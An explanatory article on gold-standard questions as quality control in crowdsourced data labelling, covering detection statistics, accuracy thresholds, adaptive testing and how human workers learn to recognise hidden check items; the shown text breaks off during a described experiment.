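# Gold-standard questions as a defense against workers who are reliable only selectively

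## What are gold questions, and what is a selectively reliable worker?

Gold questions are a quality check on people who label data for pay. The requester, the person or company paying for the labels, takes a few questions whose answers it already knows (gold items) and mixes them, unmarked, among the questions it needs answered (real items). If a worker gets many gold items wrong, the requester concludes that the rest of their work is probably bad too. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call this the most common quality-control technique in crowdsourcing, the practice of splitting a large task into small pieces and hiring many people online to do them.

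The conclusion follows only if workers behave the same way on both kinds of item. A selectively reliable worker breaks that condition by choosing to answer honestly and competently on some items but not on others.

### A labelling job with gold in it

Suppose a shop wants to know whether each of 2,000 customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentions a problem with the size, a problem with the fit, or neither. These 2,000 reviews are the real items. The shop's staff work out the correct answers for another 100 reviews, which make up the gold pool, the full set of gold items available for the job.

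Checco and colleagues report the default settings of Figure Eight, a large labelling platform formerly called CrowdFlower. A new worker first takes a quiz of ten gold questions. Workers who pass then get pages of ten reviews, nine real and one gold. To count as trusted, a worker must have answered at least four gold items and got at least 70% of them right. Three different workers answer each real item, and no worker sees the same gold item twice.

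The gold share is the fraction of the items a worker sees that are gold, and it depends on how long the worker stays. Someone who takes the quiz and then does three pages has seen 40 items, 13 of them gold, or about a third. After many pages, the share falls towards one in ten. Exposure is the number of times an item has been shown to workers. Every real review here has an exposure of three by the end of the job, while a gold review can have a much higher exposure because many workers see it, which helps them recognize it as gold.

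Those were the platform's defaults as of 2020, and Figure Eight's successor, Appen, has kept the design. According to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, the quiz is as long as one page of work, and each later page of up to 19 items includes one gold item. Workers who fail the quiz get no pay and can never enter that job again. According to Appen's *Guide To* test question settings, the requester sets the accuracy threshold and can change how often gold appears. A worker who drops below the threshold loses access to the job, and the platform disregards all their answers, including those they gave while still above it. According to Appen's *Quality Management* lesson, answers from a worker who has stayed above the threshold then replace them.

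Because each worker sees a gold item only once, the size of the gold pool also limits how much work each person can do. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold items per job. With ten used in the quiz and one on every page of ten items, each person can complete 40 to 90 pages, or 360 to 810 real items. Appen's *Guide to* test questions in Quality Flow, one of its project tools, describes a setting that lets people continue after their gold has run out, but the requester then learns nothing new about them from gold.

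Appen also offers a check that needs no answers in advance. According to Appen's *Glossary*, a requester can send a set percentage of each worker's submitted items to a second job, where expert reviewers accept, correct or reject them. This is a form of audit, a check in which an expert re-answers real items picked after the worker submits them.

Academic projects use the same scheme on a smaller scale. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset labeled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, the team set aside about 400 texts, 5% of the corpus, as gold. It tested 15 candidates on 100 of those texts, required more than 70% accuracy, and kept the three highest scorers.

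### What makes a good gold item

Checco and colleagues list five requirements for gold items, which go back to work by Oleson and colleagues in 2011. A gold item needs an objective answer that nobody can fairly dispute. It should resemble the real items in meaning and layout, and workers should rarely see it twice. Correct answers should be spread evenly across the options, because a worker who keeps finding that "neither" is right will start to expect it. The set should be small, because it costs money.

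That last requirement conflicts with all the others. Experts usually have to write the answers, and do so again for each job, because gold from a different job would not resemble the new real items. The requester then pays workers to answer these questions and learns nothing about its data from their answers. Checco and colleagues estimated this cost for one job in which workers classified sentences from political texts. Raising the gold items from 4.4% to 12.4% of the questions would have added 54% to the cost of the crowd work, based on an earlier estimate that making gold costs more than four times the minimum wage.

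So requesters economise, and rarity is the easiest thing to give up. The "honeypots" in CVAT_PLACEHOLDER

CVAT, an annotation tool for images and video, reuses checking frames called honeypots. Experts annotate a small set of frames once, and the tool inserts those same frames into many jobs. Without this reuse, its documentation notes, the number of checking frames grows in proportion to the dataset.

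Objectivity and resemblance can also conflict. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) included two gold recordings in each set of tasks, chosen by studio directors so that any attentive listener should recognise the emotion. Such recordings are a fair test of attention, but they reveal much less about how someone handles ambiguous recordings, where a requester most needs good judgement. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, the manual of another annotation tool, separates attention checks, which measure engagement, from gold standards, which measure accuracy against expert labels. For language-model training data, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls for golden questions with highly certain answers and a format like that of normal questions.

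Using gold questions to teach workers also makes the questions harder to hide. On Appen, a worker who misses a gold question normally sees the correct answer and a written reason for it, which helps them learn the task but also reveals that the question was a check. Requesters who worry about workers sharing gold questions can turn on a "Hide Answer" option, but this removes the feedback that helps workers learn.

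### What requesters do with the results

The simplest use of gold questions is to exclude workers, as the quiz and the threshold both do. Companies can also use them to set pay. In the scheme Liu and colleagues analyse, the company pays every worker a base wage, estimates their effort from their gold answers, and adds a bonus if the estimate passes a statistical test. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested several incentives on workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. Extra pay per face and bonuses after the task did not improve quality, but gold questions that gave workers regular feedback did. A version that adapted the testing and attached consequences to the results raised accuracy by 7.5% over a baseline without such feedback.

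The third use is in aggregation, combining several workers' answers to an item into one label, often with more weight for workers judged reliable. A plain majority vote weights all workers equally. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, gives an example in which three workers decide whether two product names refer to the same white iPhone 4. Two wrongly say no and outvote the third, who has the best record.

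Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* shows how workers' answers to gold questions determine the weight of their votes. In its example, eight workers label a burrito as beef, chicken or veggie, and each has a trust score based on their gold answers. The trust scores of those who chose beef add up to 4.47, out of 7.25 for all eight workers, so beef wins with a confidence of 4.47 / 7.25, or about 0.62. A worker with a perfect gold record therefore votes at full weight on every item, whether or not any gold item resembled it. Zheng and colleagues warn that even with ordinary workers, testing people on known answers may not improve the final labels.

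### Bad workers, and good ones who fail

Some workers are incompetent. They try but get answers wrong, perhaps because they read the language poorly or never understood the difference between size and fit. Others are careless, and could do the job but click through it or hand it to a chatbot. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts used a chatbot this way before losing their jobs. Both kinds of worker make mistakes on gold items about as often as on real items of the same difficulty, so their results on gold items are a fair sample of their work.

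Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, paid 1,000 CrowdFlower workers 20 cents each to fill in a 34-question survey that included two simple attention checks. Of these workers, 432 failed at least one check. Only 335 of the 568 who passed both gave perfect responses throughout, so 233 passed the checks but gave some imperfect responses. A panel of five experts then looked at the 665 workers who had failed a check or given imperfect responses, and sorted them by what they had done wrong.

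Nearly 60% of those who had failed a check were "fast deceivers", who pasted the same text into unrelated boxes or typed gibberish. Most of the imperfect workers who had passed were "rule breakers", who, for example, gave fewer keywords than the survey asked for. But over 20% of them were "smart deceivers", who carefully satisfied every visible rule but gave worthless answers, such as "one, two, three" as the keywords for their favourite kind of task. The checks in this survey were jokey questions that stood out from the rest, so the results apply more to obvious checks than to well-disguised gold. The researchers also point out that nobody can infer a worker's intentions from their answers.

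Reliable workers can also fail gold questions. Over 6% of workers in the study were "gold standard preys", who followed the instructions and gave valid responses but failed a check. They were the slowest of the groups that failed, which doesn't suggest they were rushing to get paid, and the researchers attributed their failures to lapses of attention. Others can fail by chance. A worker who gets 80% of items right will score below 70% on a ten-question quiz about one time in eight, and under Appen's rules that means no pay and a permanent ban from the job.

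Sometimes the gold answer is wrong. Appen lets workers contest a gold item, automatically pauses a job if too many workers miss or contest its gold items, and lets excluded workers back in once the requester corrects or disables the items they failed.

### Reliable by choice

A gold-spotting worker is a selectively reliable worker who takes care only on items that look like gold, usually to save effort. Smart deceivers come close to this type. A gold-spotting worker has no grudge against the shop and does not care what is in a review, only whether it might be a check. If they judge that well, their gold record is excellent while their answers to real items are close to noise.

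A targeted attacker is a selectively reliable worker who tries to corrupt the result by answering dishonestly on items chosen for their content and honestly on the rest. Tahmasebian et al., in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, describe such adversaries, who answer some tasks reliably to look like normal workers and give wrong answers on the tasks they are targeting. In the shop's job, this could be somebody with a stake in one shoe brand who labels everything correctly except the 40 reviews of that brand, which they mark "neither". Those 40 reviews are the target set, the items the attacker intends to corrupt.

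The attacker doesn't need to know which items are gold, and would get a gold review of that brand wrong just like the brand's other reviews. Detection depends on coverage, the share of gold items that fall inside the target set. The brand accounts for 2% of the reviews, so if the shop drew its gold at random from the same stock, about two of the 100 gold items would concern the brand. The attacker would answer the other 98 as a good worker does.

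The two kinds of selectivity therefore need different remedies. Disguising the gold items better defeats the gold-spotting worker, who can no longer tell when to be careful. It doesn't stop the targeted attacker, who isn't looking for gold items. One person can also combine the two strategies by corrupting a target set but answering truthfully whenever an item in it looks like a gold item.

Workers whose answers get worse over time are a different case. In the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, many people began with acceptable answers and then slipped. Among those who had passed the checks, nearly 60% of the slips came at the fourth open-ended question, which asked for the title of a second past task. Boredom or fatigue could explain some of these slips, and a tired worker does not choose which items to get wrong.

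With three answers per review, a lone attacker is usually outvoted two to one, so they have a reason to open Sybil accounts, which are multiple worker accounts controlled by one person or group. Each account has to pass the quiz and stay above the threshold, which is easy for someone who labels 98% of the reviews correctly. If two of the accounts answer a targeted review, it gets the label the attacker wants.

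## How many gold answers does it take to notice a worker who is wrong only some of the time?

Gold questions are most likely to catch a worker who cannot recognise them and who corrupts items at random. The worker's gold answers are then a fair sample of everything they submit, and the remaining question is how many gold answers are needed. Workers who adjust their effort to the test, or who choose which items to corrupt based on content, are harder to catch, so the number needed for a random corrupter is a minimum.

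### If one wrong answer is proof

Take a job so easy that an honest worker never misses a gold item. A single wrong gold answer then proves corruption. Let e be the corrupted share, meaning the fraction of items the worker deliberately gets wrong, and let g be the number of gold items they have answered. The worker gets past one gold item with probability 1 − e, and past all of them with probability (1 − e)^g. The requester therefore catches them with probability

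1 − (1 − e)^g

A worker who corrupts a fraction e of items answers all g gold questions correctly with probability (1 − e)^g. For a 95% chance of detection, this probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives g = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e). Detecting a worker who corrupts 10% of items takes 29 gold answers, and detecting one who corrupts 2% takes 149 (−2.996 / −0.0202 = 148.3, rounded up). For small e, 3/e is a close approximation.

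Few workers answer the 149 gold questions needed for a 95% chance of catching someone who corrupts 2% of their answers. In the example job that Checco and colleagues analyse, nobody answers more than 19, which gives at most a 32% chance. Liu and colleagues recommend a set of a few tens up to a hundred golden questions, partly because having too few leaves the system open to attack. A worker who corrupts 2% of their answers and answers all hundred still escapes 13% of the time. If one question in ten is gold, this worker will have answered 1,341 real questions by the 149th gold one, and corrupted about 27 of them.

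### When honest workers also make mistakes

Honest people do get gold items wrong, and this changes the numbers far more than one might expect. Suppose a worker is 90% accurate when honest, and always gives a wrong answer when corrupting. Their total error rate is the corrupted share plus the honest mistakes on everything else:

e + (1 − e) × 10%

Corrupting 10% of items raises a worker's error rate from 10% to 19%, while corrupting 2% raises it only to 11.8%. The requester has to decide how many gold errors are too many, and risks accusing an honest worker or clearing a dishonest one. A common compromise is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, which has a 5% chance of a false accusation and a 20% chance of a miss.

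Factories have the same problem when they want to know whether a production line has started to turn out more defects. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula. With p₀ for the honest error rate and p₁ for the corrupted one, the number of gold answers N must be at least

[ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

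The constants 1.645 and 0.842 cut off the top 5% and the top 20% of a normal curve. The square roots measure how much a worker's score varies by chance, and the denominator is the gap the requester is trying to detect.

For 10% corruption, the square roots are 0.300 and 0.392, so the numerator is 0.494 + 0.330 = 0.824. Dividing by the gap of 0.09 gives 9.15, and squaring that gives 84 gold answers. Over 84 answers, an honest worker makes 8.4 errors on average and the corrupting worker makes 16, and the cut-off is about 13.

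With 2% corruption, the numerator hardly changes, at 0.765, but the gap shrinks to 0.018. Their ratio is 42.5, and squaring it gives about 1,800 gold answers.

| Corrupted share | Honest workers never err; 95% detection | Honest workers are 90% accurate; 80% detection, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 10% | 29 | 84 |
| 5% | 59 | 309 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,807 |
| 1% | 299 | 7,052 |

Halving the corrupted share roughly doubles the gold needed in the middle column and roughly quadruples it in the right-hand one. The gap would be wider if the right-hand column didn't assume only 80% detection. At 95% detection, noticing 2% corruption would take about 3,240 gold answers. The formula approximates a count of errors with a smooth curve, and NIST's correction for this adds 1/(p₁ − p₀), which raises 84 to 95 and 1,807 to 1,862.

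If one item in ten is gold, a single worker in the shop's job would have to give 16,200 real answers to reach 1,800 gold answers. The shop has only 100 gold reviews, and each can be used only once per person, so it cannot run the test for 2% corruption.

Easier gold questions greatly reduce the number of gold answers needed. If honest workers get 99% of gold items right, noticing 2% corruption takes about 240 gold answers, or 290 with the correction. This is a good statistical argument for gold with obvious answers, at least against a worker who corrupts at random, because that worker spoils obvious items as often as hard ones.

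The test also assumes that the requester knows how accurate the worker would be without the corruption, and usually the requester doesn't. A worker who is 90% accurate but corrupts 10% of items gets 81% of the gold right, the same as an honest worker who is 81% accurate. If both workers' errors fall at random, the requester can't tell them apart with any number of gold answers.

### What a fixed threshold permits

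In practice most requesters skip the test and set a minimum score. A worker with honest accuracy a who corrupts a share e of items scores a × (1 − e) on average. Setting that equal to the threshold T and solving gives the most they can corrupt while still sitting at the line:

e = 1 − T/a

With Figure Eight's default of 70% and a worker who is 90% accurate, e = 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 22%. Over the 810 real reviews that one person could label in the shop's job, that is 180 deliberately wrong answers. More accurate workers can deliberately get a larger share wrong, 29% for a worker who is 99% accurate but less than 7% for one who is 75% accurate.

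A worker who aims exactly at the line will soon drop below it by bad luck, so a sensible one leaves a margin. However, the entry quiz consists entirely of gold, so the worker knows to answer honestly there. If the platform counts quiz answers towards the running score, our 90%-accurate worker starts the job with about nine right answers out of ten. After 30 more gold items they need 28 right out of 40, so 19 of the 30 are enough, and the corrupted share can rise to about 30%.

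A higher accuracy threshold limits how many items a selectively reliable worker can corrupt, but it also rejects more honest workers. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) compares three research projects that set crowd workers the same kind of task, finding stated relations in text. The projects used gold shares of 13%, 20% and 30% and accuracy thresholds of 67%, 80% and 85%, and none described a method for choosing them. A worker who is otherwise 90% accurate could corrupt about 26% of items and still meet the 67% threshold, but under 6% with the 85% threshold. With 20 gold answers, an honest worker who is 90% accurate falls below 85% by chance about 13% of the time.

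Ipeirotis, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, also objects that a fixed threshold gives good workers no reason to do better than just clear it, and removes decent workers whose answers would still have been useful. He adds that raw accuracy can rank a spammer above a conscientious worker. In his example, workers sort websites into adult and general, and 85% of the sites are general. A spammer who marks every site "general" has an error rate of 15%, while a conscientious worker who gets 80% of each kind right has an error rate of 20%. Splitting the gold questions evenly between the two kinds of site would expose this spammer, who would then miss half of them.

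### The damage done before exclusion

A different way to judge a gold scheme is to ask how much a dishonest worker gets done before the requester removes them. Go back to the easy job, where any wrong gold answer means exclusion, and let q be the gold share. Now ignore all the worker's honest answers and look only at the items they corrupt. Each of these is gold with probability q and real with probability 1 − q. The first one that turns out to be gold ends the worker's time on the job. The expected number of corrupted real items before that is

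(1 − q) / q

On average, a worker leaves 19 corrupted real items behind at a gold share of 5%, and 9 at 10%, whatever their corruption rate. The rate affects only how long they last before being caught. At a 10% gold share, a worker who corrupts 2% of items lasts about 500 items, and one who corrupts 20% lasts about 50. Corrupting items less often therefore doesn't increase the total damage, provided the requester keeps supplying fresh gold for as long as the worker stays.

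Appen does better than this because it discards all the answers of a worker it excludes, so the only damage comes from workers who are never caught. Computer scientists analyzed this case for volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend their idle computers to a large calculation such as SETI@home's search through radio telescope data. Some volunteers return false results on purpose. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes spot-checking, in which the central computer checks each result with probability q. When it catches a bad result, it voids everything that volunteer has returned, has the work redone and bans the volunteer.

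If the requester checks results at rate q and discards all of a caught worker's answers, a saboteur who falsifies a share s of n results has probability (1 − qs)^n of escaping detection and leaving sn bad results behind. Raising s adds bad results but lowers the chance of keeping any. The saboteur does the most expected damage by planning about 1/q bad results, which survive with probability of about 0.37 (1/e). The expected lasting damage per saboteur is therefore about 0.37/q, or 3.7 bad results at a 10% checking rate, compared with 9 if the requester keeps a caught worker's earlier answers.

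If a fraction f of all volunteers are saboteurs, this gives the bound that Sarmenta states for the final error rate:

f/(1 − f) × 1/(2.718 × q × n)

If a fifth of volunteers are malicious, 10% of the assigned work is spot-checks and each volunteer returns 50 results, at most about 1.8% of the final results are wrong. The checks add 11% to the work. Voting, which gives each piece of work to several volunteers until enough of them agree, at least doubles the work. In simulations with 200 volunteers, a fifth of them malicious, reaching an error rate of one in a million took about three times the basic computing time with both methods combined, and by extrapolation would take more than 32 times with voting alone.

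These results depend on the ban keeping saboteurs out. If they can return under new names after l results, the bound becomes f/(ql), and the error rate no longer falls as the job gets longer. With the same fifth of saboteurs and 10% checking, the bound is 4% if an identity lasts 50 results and 20% if it lasts only 10, which is the error rate the saboteurs would cause with no checking.

Sybil accounts do the same thing in crowd work. If first-error exclusion allows 9 corrupted items per account, 20 accounts allow 180. Using several accounts also spreads the evidence across them. Suppose one person who corrupts 2% of items answers 149 gold items through ten accounts, about 15 each. The chance that at least one account gets a gold item wrong is still 95%, but the chance for any given account is only about 26%, so the requester removes two or three accounts and the rest keep working. Unless the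 requester can link the accounts, each new one also starts with a clean record.

Volunteer computing can exclude a computer at its first error and lose few honest helpers, because a working computer nearly always returns the right result. Applied to human labellers who are 90% accurate, the same rule would exclude 65% by the end of a ten-question quiz and 86% after 19 gold answers. Even among workers who are 99% accurate, it would exclude 17% after 19 gold answers.

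The requester has to tolerate some errors, which lets selectively reliable workers stay. Applying the 70% threshold once, after 19 gold answers, removes fewer than 1% of honest workers who are 90% accurate, but only 14% of workers who corrupt a tenth of their items. By then, each worker in the second group has put about eight false answers into 81 real items.

### The square-root rule

A common rule of thumb is to set the number of gold items to about the square root of the number of items each worker labels. It comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler. Hettiachchi and colleagues repeat it for estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price, in which the requester judges workers by their gold answers alone. The rule is correct for the problem it solves, but catching cheats is a different problem.

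In their model workers estimate quantities such as prices or sports scores. Each answer is the true value, plus a constant bias belonging to the worker, plus random noise from a normal distribution. Each worker answers ℓ items in total, of which k are control items (their name for gold). The requester first estimates each worker's bias from the control items alone, then subtracts it from their other answers and averages across workers. If each real item gets r answers, the expected squared error of the result is proportional to

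(1/r) × (1 + 1/k)

More control items improve the second factor, because the requester knows each worker's bias better. They also use up answers that could have gone to real items, so r, which is proportional to ℓ − k, shrinks. The best k therefore minimises (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k), which gives k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, or roughly √ℓ. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best k becomes √(3ℓ).

The theory held up well on 386 people's forecasts of American football games. On 155 students' guesses of household prices, the best number of control items was somewhat larger than the theory predicted, but using the theoretical number reduced accuracy only slightly.

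The square-root rule balances the cost of gold questions against the benefit of correcting workers, and it assumes that workers answer sincerely and behave the same way on control items as on the rest. It also assumes continuous quantities. For a worker who labels 900 items, it suggests about 30 gold answers. Even if honest workers never err, that many gives only a 45% chance of catching a worker who corrupts 2% of their labels. A 95% chance takes 149 gold answers, which the rule would suggest only for someone who labels more than 22,000 items.

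Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also find that a requester needs far fewer control items, about ℓ/√n for n real items, when estimating workers' biases and the true answers together. This joint method learns from agreement between workers as well as from gold. The reduction depends heavily on the model being right. When they fitted simulated workers with a model that wrongly assumed no bias, the joint method needed almost half of each worker's items to be controls and still did worse than the plain two-step method.

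### Testing that adapts to the worker

Using a fixed number of gold items is wasteful because some workers can be identified early. The requester can instead update an estimate after each gold answer and stop when it is clear enough. Suppose the requester wants to distinguish an honest 90%-accurate worker from one who also corrupts 10% of items, and starts at even odds. Each wrong gold answer multiplies the odds of corruption by 0.19/0.10 = 1.9, and each right answer multiplies them by 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. The requester stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour study repeated testing of job candidates in this way, as a random walk on the logarithm of the odds.

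On average, the walk ends after about 72 gold answers for the corrupting worker and 87 for the honest one. A fixed-length test with the same 5% error rates needs 161, so adaptive stopping saves about half. For a worker who corrupts 2% of answers, the average is still around 1,500, because an error rate of 11.8% is hard to distinguish from the honest worker's 10%.

Bragg and colleagues built a controller that decides, before each item in a live job, whether to give the worker a gold question, give them a real one, or dismiss them and hire someone else. They describe the usual practice of giving every worker the same share of gold questions, between 10% and 30%, as arbitrary and wasteful. The controller assumes that each worker is either skilled or unskilled, may quit at any time, and may start guessing at random. Random guessing represents both bored workers and spammers who behave until they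 think the testing has stopped. The requester sets a target accuracy, which determines the penalty for wrong answers. At a target of 75%, one wrong answer cancels three right ones.

The controller starts with a standard policy of 20% gold questions and learns how the workers behave from the results. In simulations, it settled on many gold questions at the start, then about one in every six, with extra ones after a wrong answer. When simulated workers never lapsed, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start.

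The researchers then replayed three sets of real answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which workers had matched names in sentences to Wikipedia articles. The target accuracy was 85%. On one dataset, accuracy was 79.8% with no testing, 87.5% when every worker got a single batch of tests at the start, and 90.8% with the controller, which collected somewhat fewer labels. The controller's reward, by the project's own measure, was 111% higher than the single batch's. On the dataset with the weakest workers, no policy reached the target. The gains were largest where poor workers stayed and answered many questions. Elsewhere, most poor workers left before anyone needed to dismiss them.

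These replays shuffled each worker's answers into random order, so they don't test how the method handles workers who get worse over time. The model also has no category for skilled workers who are occasionally dishonest. In the simulations, the skilled class averaged 90% accuracy and the unskilled 60%. Ignoring lapses, gold answers from anyone more than about 77% accurate push the estimate towards "skilled", and the push gets stronger the longer they stay. A 90%-accurate worker can corrupt up to 14% of items and remain above that line. The controller would be right to keep them by the requester's own standard, since the target in those simulations was only 75%.

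## How do workers come to recognise gold items?

The arithmetic so far assumes that workers cannot tell gold items from real ones. If they can, collecting more gold answers hardly helps, because the gold score only measures how workers perform when they know they are being checked.

A worker doesn't have to spot every gold item to benefit. Take a gold-spotting worker in the shop's job who gets 90% of reviews right when trying. They try only on reviews they believe are gold, and pick one of the three answers at random on the rest. If they recognise a share r of the gold they meet, their average gold score is

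0.9r + (1 − r)/3

A worker who recognises about two in three gold items (r ≈ 0.65) can guess on every real review and still reach the 70% threshold.

### Repetition

The most obvious sign of a gold item is that it appears twice. Workers rarely get the same ordinary item again, so a repeated item is probably a check. Appen shows each gold item to a worker only once, but that limit applies to one account in one job. A worker who takes several jobs that use the same gold items, or who runs several accounts, can still see an item again.

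Repetition across workers reveals much more. If the average worker in the shop's job takes the quiz and does three pages, the shop needs about 222 workers to collect its 6,000 real answers. Those workers also answer about 2,890 gold questions, which is about 29 answers for each of the 100 gold reviews, compared with three for each real one. Once 50 workers have taken the quiz, about three-quarters of the gold reviews have already appeared at least four times, more than any real review ever will.

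Workers can recognise gold items because the pool is small and the same items have to be reused across workers. An individual can't see the repetition, because each person meets each item only once, but a group can by combining counts of the items its members have seen. Checco, Bates and Demartini described this in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) and extended the work two years later.

For the extended version, Checco and colleagues replayed the logs of a real job in which 336 workers made 29,594 judgements on 2,700 questions about the policy area and left–right position of sentences from political texts. Gold was hard to spot in this job because an unusually high 12.4% of the questions were gold, ten people had answered each real question, and gold questions looked exactly like the rest, so workers could identify them only by how often they appeared. The researchers also thinned out the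 data to imitate more ordinary jobs, with 4.4% gold or with four answers per real question.

They then simulated workers who shared their counts and wanted to save time. Until the counts were large enough to be informative, the simulated workers behaved as the original workers had. After that, they spent time only on questions with at least a 50% estimated chance of being gold. They answered the gold questions among these as the original workers had, mistakes included, and answered at random any gold questions the counts had missed.

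In every version, average accuracy on gold stayed above the job's 70% threshold. When either the gold share or the number of answers per real question was low, a page took about a fifth of the original time, because workers had to look at only two questions in ten. One of those would be the page's gold question, so workers looked at roughly one real question in nine, and only because the counts wrongly indicated that it was gold.

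A second, larger log of 76,183 judgements by 230 workers, with 4.3% gold and five answers per question, gave a weaker result. Accuracy fell by 4% and the time spent fell by about half, but workers again stayed above the threshold.

These simulations assume that every worker in the job takes part. If only a tenth of the workers share their counts, by the end of the job they know about as much as the full group would have known after a tenth of the work. Checco and colleagues judge the time saved in that case to be negligible. So the method depends on how well workers organise, which can't be determined from the logs.

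### Appearance

Workers can also recognise gold items by how easy they are. Requesters have good reasons to choose clear items, but these stand out when the surrounding items are ambiguous.

Forensic laboratories offer the best evidence on how easily workers can recognise gold items by appearance alone, because some of them use a form of gold question that is rarely repeated. The Houston Forensic Science Center plants fake cases among the evidence that its analysts examine for the police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team invents a suspect, an address and an offence, prepares evidence with a known answer, and submits it through the police property room. By 2018, the laboratory aimed for planted cases to make up 5% of each section's work.

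Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily. Firearms examiners knew that 40 of them were checks. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 as checks, or about 6%.

| Section | Planted cases completed | Recognised by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 |
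| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
| Biology, digital, and audio and video | 30 | 0 |

Most of the clues were small. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. One examiner thought the fired evidence looked "too clean", and another recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection. An analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar where people would not normally hold it. The first drug samples were laboratory standards bought from a supplier, which did not resemble drugs sold on the street in Houston.

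The quality team learned from each discovery. Its members wrote more messily or with the wrong hand, and got the police to give them seized drugs that were due for destruction. An analyst who correctly called out a planted case and explained why got a Starbucks gift card, and one who called out a real case owed a dollar. The 6% is hard to interpret because it leaves out any analyst who noticed a planted case and kept quiet, but the reward also made analysts unusually alert, as Hundl and colleagues acknowledge.

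Still, 6% is far below the 65% that the gold-spotting worker needs. A customer review also carries fewer clues than a crowbar, so a good imitation should be easier to make. But Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs takes at least two full-time staff, and few people who commission labels have anyone assigned to make gold items look ordinary.

Planted evidence can be difficult too. The quality team arranged the shot, so it knows which gun fired the bullet even when the bullet is hard to read. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases completed by June 2021, some of which the laboratory deliberately made difficult. The examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but they called 40% of the comparisons inconclusive. Requesters can't do the same for most labelling jobs, because they have to get the answers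 to hard items from experts, who may disagree.

### Position

By default, Figure Eight puts exactly one gold item on every page of ten questions, so a worker who has found it can answer the other nine carelessly. Checco and colleagues point out that this is safe because the pattern is regular. Without that pattern, any unmarked question might be a gold item too new for its count to have risen.

Hettiachchi and colleagues, whose face-labelling study appeared earlier, gave workers one gold image for every four ordinary ones and shifted the sequence so that workers couldn't predict the next check by counting. In their most successful design, however, checks became predictable after a low score. A worker who scored too low on a gold image immediately got more gold images, one after another, until they passed or the system blocked them. The system also showed workers their scores, so anyone who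 had just done badly could work out that the next image was a check.

### Feedback on missed items

Telling honest workers which gold items they got wrong trains them. Written instructions rarely settle every case, and corrections show workers how the requester distinguishes, for example, a size problem from a fit problem.

Hettiachchi and colleagues improved workers' accuracy by using gold with feedback, which they call visible gold. After submitting a gold photograph, workers saw their own boxes beside the correct ones and the number of faces they had missed. This alone raised the average accuracy score from 73.7 to 75.5 out of 100. Adding follow-up checks, bonuses and a running score raised it to 79.3.

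Part of the benefit of visible gold may come from reminding workers to be careful rather than from teaching them. Workers who got all their visible gold at the start did worse over time, as did those who got none, while those who kept getting it held steady. Workers got feedback only after submitting a photograph, so they could not know in advance which ones were gold and had to be careful with all of them.

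Afterwards, though, the worker knows that this photograph is gold. That does no harm if they never see it again or tell anyone about it. Hettiachchi and colleagues concede that workers can easily flag such items, and that other workers with the right software may then detect them in advance. Their experiment couldn't measure this sharing because it used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had already passed a quality check, and gave them no reason to share anything.

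Appen's feedback reveals less, because it covers only the gold items that a worker misses. But in the shop's job, if workers miss 10% of the 2,890 gold questions they answer, the platform still identifies a gold review to a worker about 290 times, or roughly three times on average for each review in the pool. It most often reveals the reviews that most workers get wrong.

### Comparing notes

Workers can recognise gold much more easily when they share what they have seen. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, observe that workers can identify gold by comparing the tasks they received and looking for overlap. Their example is a class whose students grade each other's homework. If the teacher gives every student the same pre-graded project, they can identify it by asking one another whether they also got the app where the ball goes through the green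 wall.

In the shop's job, workers can learn the gold items quickly from the quiz. Each quiz shows ten reviews drawn at random from the 100 gold ones, and workers know that all ten are gold. If ten workers compare their quizzes, together they will have seen about 65 of the 100, which is roughly the share a worker needs to recognise to be able to guess on all the other reviews.

Workers already talk to each other, mostly for harmless reasons. Checco and colleagues mention forums where people recommend jobs and discuss hourly pay, and a site where they review requesters. But the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts that offer Mechanical Turk worker identities for sale.

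### What workers do when they know

The log replays assume that a worker who recognises gold will neglect the other questions. Checco and colleagues also ran a live job to see what workers do in practice. The job was the same as the shop's and involved 244 workers from 46 countries. Each page held five reviews, one of them gold. A control group worked normally. In a second group, a coloured box marked every gold review. A third group got unreliable marks, because the software flagged a third of the gold reviews with high confidence, flagged a third with low confidence, and missed the rest.

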